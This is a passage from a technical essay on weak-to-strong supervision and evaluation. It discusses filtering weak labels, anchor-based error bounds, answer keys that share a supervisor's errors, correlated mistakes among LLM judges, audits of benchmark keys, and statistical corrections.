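The results by difficulty in *Trust Functions* support this objection. With the weakest supervisor in mathematics, the filter kept 239 of the 335 easiest problems, and about 80 percent of the labels it kept were correct. At difficulty 4 and above, it kept only 51 of 1,847 problems, and about 20 percent of those labels were correct. The filter rejected most of the hard labels, which were mostly unreliable, but it couldn't pick out the reliable ones.

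A filter can have a high AUROC even if it can't distinguish correct labels from wrong ones at the same difficulty level. For example, a filter that scored the 300 questions only by whether they were easy, medium or hard would have an AUROC of 0.82, because most correct labels are on easier questions. The mathematics filters in *Trust Functions* had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.83 on the olympiad problems.

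Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) found this pattern in programming in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* They tested six ways to predict whether a program is correct without running it. These predictors transferred fairly well from one benchmark to another, but mostly by detecting problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking programs for the same problem. The researchers also tried to predict whether a model's verdict on a program was right, which is closer to judging a supervisor's labels. None of the predictors for that task transferred reliably between benchmarks.

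Another filter estimates whether the student knows the answer, so that the supervisor's label is used only when the student probably doesn't. Lang, Huang and Li (*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2025) trained such a filter on school science questions. On another set of science questions, its AUROC was 89 percent, and the method raised PGR from 45 to 71 percent. On grade-school mathematics, which was harder for the model, the AUROC was 48 percent, slightly worse than guessing. The subject had changed as well as the difficulty, but a filter trained on the mathematics problems still reached only 69 percent.

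A developer can try to reach hard problems in smaller steps. In a chess experiment from *Trust Functions*, each student then supervised the next larger one, with a new filter at each step. The final student solved 48.2 percent of the puzzles, compared with 44.1 percent when the smallest model supervised it directly. But the researchers had many correctly labeled puzzles for training the filters, and they didn't make the puzzles harder from one step to the next.

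The best reply to the objection is that the developer can test the filter on a random sample of hard problems with known answers. Suppose n of these anchors score above a threshold, and a share r of their labels is wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the true error rate above that threshold is at most

r + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer can lower the threshold, and so keep more labels, as long as this bound stays below an acceptable error rate. In a test with 3,000 chess puzzles, a limit of 10 percent and δ = 0.1, the rule kept 16 percent of the labels, and fewer than 10 percent of those were wrong. The guarantee holds for a threshold chosen in advance. When the researchers corrected for having tried thousands of thresholds, none of them passed, although trying fewer thresholds or choosing one on separate data would help.

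This test requires many anchors on hard problems. If 5 percent of the kept labels are wrong, proving an error rate below 10 percent takes about 460 anchors above the threshold. Testing a filter that keeps 3 percent of hard problems, as in the mathematics experiment, would take more than 15,000 anchors in total. The test also can't detect the bias from selecting by label, since a filter that kept only the forty correctly labeled series would pass with no errors. But it protects the developer from a filter that fails outright, because if no threshold passes, the developer can discard the hard labels and train on the easy ones.

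## Measuring performance when test labels share the supervisor's errors

However a developer trains a student, if the supervisor also labels the test set, the score measures how well the student matches the supervisor's rule g, which may differ from the true rule f.

In the example of the 300 questions, the supervisor answers "yes" to all 100 hard questions and is right on 40. If the test uses these answers as its labels, a student that gets every hard question right scores 40 percent. A student that is right 90 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the supervisor's, scores 42 percent, because it matches 36 of the 40 correct labels and 6 of the 60 wrong ones. A student that has learned the supervisor's false belief scores 100 percent.

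Label errors do less harm on the medium questions. Suppose the developer collects one label per question to use as the answer key, and 80 of the labels are correct. The perfect student scores 80 percent and the 90 percent student scores 74 percent. Both scores are too low, but the better student still scores higher.

*False Confidence* (2026) scored one model's outlines of neck bones on 76 medical images against two sets of labels. The outlines scored 0.897 against experts' labels and 0.973 against a related model's labels, where 1 means perfect overlap. Both models had trained partly on the same expert labels, so they made some of the same mistakes.

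### A formula for the score

For yes/no questions, let a be the student's accuracy and s the supervisor's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

score = as + (1 − a)(1 − s) = (1 − s) + (2s − 1)a.

Each additional point of accuracy therefore changes the score by 2s − 1 points, which is +0.6 on the medium questions and −0.2 on the hard ones. The key ranks students correctly if the supervisor is right more than half the time, and in reverse order if it is right less often than that. If the supervisor is right exactly half the time, every student scores 50 percent.

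When a question has more than two answer options, two wrong answers can differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the term for shared errors by k − 1, where k is the number of options. This assumes that independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Under that assumption, models keep their ranking if the supervisor's accuracy is above 1/k, or 25 percent with four options.

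Errors are often not independent. Let c be the covariance between the student being right and the supervisor being right. It equals the share of questions that both get wrong, minus the share we would expect from independent errors. The share that both get right rises by the same amount, so

score = as + (1 − a)(1 − s) + 2c.

For the student that imitates the supervisor on the hard questions, a and s are both 0.4 and c is 0.24, which gives 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.48 = 1.

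If student A is more accurate than student B, A also gets the higher score as long as

(2s − 1)(a_A − a_B) > 2(c_B − c_A).

Suppose a supervisor labels a test of yes-or-no questions and is right 80 percent of the time. Model A is right 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of the supervisor's. Model B is right 85 percent of the time. If B's errors were independent too, B and the supervisor would both be wrong on 3 percent of the questions. If they are both wrong on more than 4.5 percent, B scores higher than A against the supervisor's labels.

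The ranking can reverse completely even when the supervisor is usually right. Suppose every student correctly answers all the questions the supervisor does, plus some others. Each student's remaining errors then match errors in the key, so a student with accuracy a scores s + (1 − a), where s is the supervisor's accuracy. With s = 0.8, students that are right 90, 95 and 100 percent of the time score 90, 85 and 80 percent. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this reversal for yes/no questions. The paper also tests Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for the multiple-choice exam MMLU. That model was right on 79 percent of the questions, but the ten best models ended up in a very different order. If all we know is that a key marks a share r of each student's answers correctly, we can trust it to rank only students whose true scores differ by more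 than 2(1 − r), which is 10 percentage points at r = 0.95.

Random mistakes in an answer key are less serious. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations and found that model rankings stayed stable, though it notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) points out that a wrong label in a fixed key is wrong for every model. In its simulations, treating the mistakes as separate for each model overstated the noise by a factor of 1.8 to 3.

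### Same labels, opposite decisions

A developer without correct labels knows neither s nor c. Li and Cai work out what is missing when the answers are numbers and error is the average squared difference from the truth.

Their main case is the linear student described earlier, which inherits the errors it can represent and drops the rest. The true rule may also contain something the student can't represent. If A now stands for the average square of that missing piece,

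supervisor's error = inherited part + dropped part,

student's error = inherited part + A.

The student is more accurate than its supervisor only if the dropped part is larger than A. This explains why, in the earlier example, supervisors with an average error of 5 produced students with errors of 3 and 6. The two parts of the supervisors' error were 4 and 1, and A was 2. The student that inherited the 1 had an error of 3, and the student that inherited the 4 had an error of 6.

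The developer can't measure these parts without knowing f. In Li and Cai's example, each problem has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Supervisor 1 gives the label 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 gives −2u + z − v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2. The correct answer is either u/2 + v or −u/2 − v.

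| | If the truth is u/2 + v | If the truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Error of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight for supervisor 1 in a mixture | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The problems, the labels, the trained students and the average squared disagreement between each student and its supervisor, which is 1, are the same in both columns. But the developer should use supervisor 1's answers directly if the first truth holds, while supervisor 1's student gives better answers if the second holds. A developer who mixes the two supervisors' labels can do no better than weight them equally, which makes the student's error 0.25 higher than necessary under either truth.

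Anchors provide the missing information. If h is the student's rule, then

supervisor's error − student's error = average of g² − average of h² − 2 × average of f(g − h).

The developer can calculate the first two averages without correct labels. To estimate the third, they multiply each anchor's correct answer by the difference between the supervisor's label and the student's answer, and average the results. For supervisor 1, the first two averages are 6 and 5, and the third is 1 under one truth and −1 under the other. The difference in error is therefore −1 or 3. Because only two truths are possible here, a single anchor without noise would be enough to identify the correct one.

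The number of anchors needed to decide whether the student beats its supervisor generally grows with the noise in the anchors and with the inverse square of the difference in error, so halving the difference quadruples the number. It also depends on how many separate unknown quantities the developer's decisions depend on. In simulations, about 100 to 110 anchors were enough for up to 256 such decisions if all of them depended on the same unknown quantity. When the decisions depended on unrelated quantities, the number rose from 175 for two decisions to 749 for 256.

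To choose how much to trust each supervisor, the developer needs to know the truth only along the directions in which the candidate students differ. There are at most m − 1 such directions for m supervisors, however many features the student has. With n anchors, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most v²(m − 1)/n, where v² bounds the average square of an anchor's answer. With five supervisors, v² = 1 and 400 anchors, the bound is 0.01. Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained can further reduce the number of anchors needed, but developers don't have such knowledge about language models. Random anchors can also miss rare kinds of problems. A kind that makes up 1 percent of all problems is absent from 100 random anchors 37 percent of the time.

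These results apply to squared error and to one linear learner that all the supervisors share, such as a network in which only the last layer is trained. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model isn't linear, and Li and Cai leave other measures of error as an open question. All their experiments use synthetic data, so their anchor counts shouldn't be taken as the number needed to test a language model. The basic ambiguity doesn't depend on these restrictions, because adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from the supervisor's errors leaves the labels unchanged.

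### Errors that models share

Developers often have another model mark the test. This works better if the marking model's errors are unrelated to the student's. Goel and colleagues measure the similarity of two models by

(observed agreement − agreement expected from independent errors) / (1 − agreement expected from independent errors).

The result is 0 for models with independent errors and 1 for models that always confidently give the same answers.

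Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to difficult exam questions without the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent against 41 percent). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, including models from different developers. In weak-to-strong training, students gained less from supervisors whose errors resembled their own. These findings are correlational, because the researchers did not vary the models' similarity to test its effect.

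*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two of 71 models were both wrong on a four-option question, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. When the researchers used one model's answers as the key, models less accurate than that one scored too high and more accurate ones scored too low. If test labels share the supervisor's errors, a developer should likewise expect a student that is better than its supervisor to score too low.

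Adding more judges helps less when they make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

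### Wrong answers in benchmark keys

People usually write the answer keys for public benchmarks, and recent audits have found many mistakes in the hardest benchmarks. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark covering many fields. They accepted 668 questions as published, revised 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original problem or answer was wrong.

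Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review six benchmarks. On three that draw on public exercises and exams, the physicists reviewed 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6-Sol and attributed only four to the model. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong answer keys or grading errors. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key gave the equivalent √6P/18.

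On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the same model's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after the review. The rise came almost entirely from leaving out 86 questions, because the model got about 95 of the original 202 questions right on average and about 91 of the remaining 116. Leaving out flawed questions is reasonable, but the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by the model had failed, so the model still got credit when it gave the same wrong answer as the key. The original score was too low, but the corrected score may therefore be too high.

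*Jais 3* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in an audit that removed 5.3 percent of 69,168 items from Arabic benchmarks. The audit could not detect defects in items where every selected model's answer matched the key. Such defects are likely to exist, because keys can contain systematic errors too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found many keys that treat percentage growth or depreciation as linear. A student with the same misconception would get full marks on those questions.

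Using a model as the auditor is cheaper but reintroduces shared errors. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the keys of 612 medical questions, with a second reviewer instructed to defend each key. They rejected 125 keys. Removing those questions raised all 12 models' accuracy by two to three points and hardly changed their ranking. On 94 questions, no model gave the key's answer and at least eight gave the same alternative. The audit rejected the key on 59 of these, where either the key may be wrong or the auditor may share the models' error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared a pair of AI judges with a human annotator. The judges found about two thirds of the wrong labels in one part of an image benchmark, but almost none in another benchmark.

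### Anchors and statistical correction

The most direct remedy is to score the student only on anchors. This method can't detect mistakes in the anchors' own labels or failures on kinds of problems the anchors don't include. Comparing several students doesn't help, because an error in the reference labels shifts every model's measured error in the same way (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026).

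A developer can also combine a few anchors with many of the supervisor's labels. Prediction-powered inference estimates

true accuracy ≈ score with the supervisor's key + average over anchors of (correct mark − supervisor's mark).

A mark is 1 for an answer counted as right and 0 otherwise. On the hard questions, the perfect student scores 40 percent with the supervisor's key. The anchors show that this is about 60 points too low, so the corrected score is about 100 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any number of labels, as long as the anchors and the other test questions are independent samples from the same distribution.

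But it saves few anchors when the student is better than the supervisor. Dorner and colleagues show that the supervisor's labels can multiply the effective number of anchors by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the correct marks and the supervisor's marks. For the 90 percent student on the medium questions, ρ² is about 0.17, so 400 anchors combined with the supervisor's labels give at most the precision of about 480 anchors alone. The factor cannot exceed 2 if the supervisor's marks are right at least half the time but are no more accurate than the student's answers.

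Another correction uses the supervisor's error rates. If the supervisor accepts a correct answer with probability q₁ and rejects a wrong one with probability q₀, then

true accuracy = (score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

A developer might measure q₀ and q₁ on one student's answers and reuse them for other students. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which sharing error rates made a comparison less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge model's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, so the denominator was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. Prediction-powered inference with separate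 anchors for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

Neither correction detects errors in the anchors. Both can also become outdated if further training makes a student's wrong answers more persuasive, because the supervisor then makes different mistakes from the ones the developer measured.

Correcting for a suspected bias without anchors is riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to remove judges' preference for longer texts. In a set of human-rated summaries, the longer ones really were better, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52 to 43 percent.

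### Consistency checks

Some errors produce contradictions that a developer can find without an answer key. Suppose a student answers that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has a finite sum. The developer can ask whether 1/3 + 1/4 is at least 1/2, whether the next four terms add up to at least 1/2, and whether the same is true of the next eight terms and every later group, each twice as long as the one before. A student that answers "yes" each time has contradicted itself, since infinitely many halves have no finite sum. A supervisor who holds the false belief could follow each step of this argument.

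If a student's answers to related questions contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. The developer also has to come up with the related questions, and a student whose false answers are consistent with each other passes every such check.

Repeating a question or asking another model is a weaker check because it tests only whether the answers agree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models were wrong on six of 46 difficult science questions, and when models from two companies shared a wrong answer, they usually gave it consistently. The sample is small, but the results fit the larger studies of shared errors.

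### Outcomes that become known later

A developer can sometimes get test labels by waiting for real-world outcomes, such as whether a drug lowers mortality in a clinical trial or whether a forecast comes true. Because the supervisor's beliefs don't affect these outcomes, the outcomes can expose even a misconception that every person and model shares.

Outcomes can't expose errors that leave no trace, such as a security flaw that nobody exploits or a false step in an argument whose conclusion happens to be true. They can also be ambiguous, since a patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis. If the supervisor decides what counts as a success, the recorded outcomes can contain the supervisor's errors too.

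Outcomes are also often missing for a biased selection of cases. If a company runs only the programs its reviewers approve, it may discover which approvals were mistakes, but never which rejected programs would have worked. A student that repeats the reviewers' wrong rejections then looks no worse than one that corrects them. Even if every outcome is eventually known, it may come years after the developer had to decide whether to use the student.
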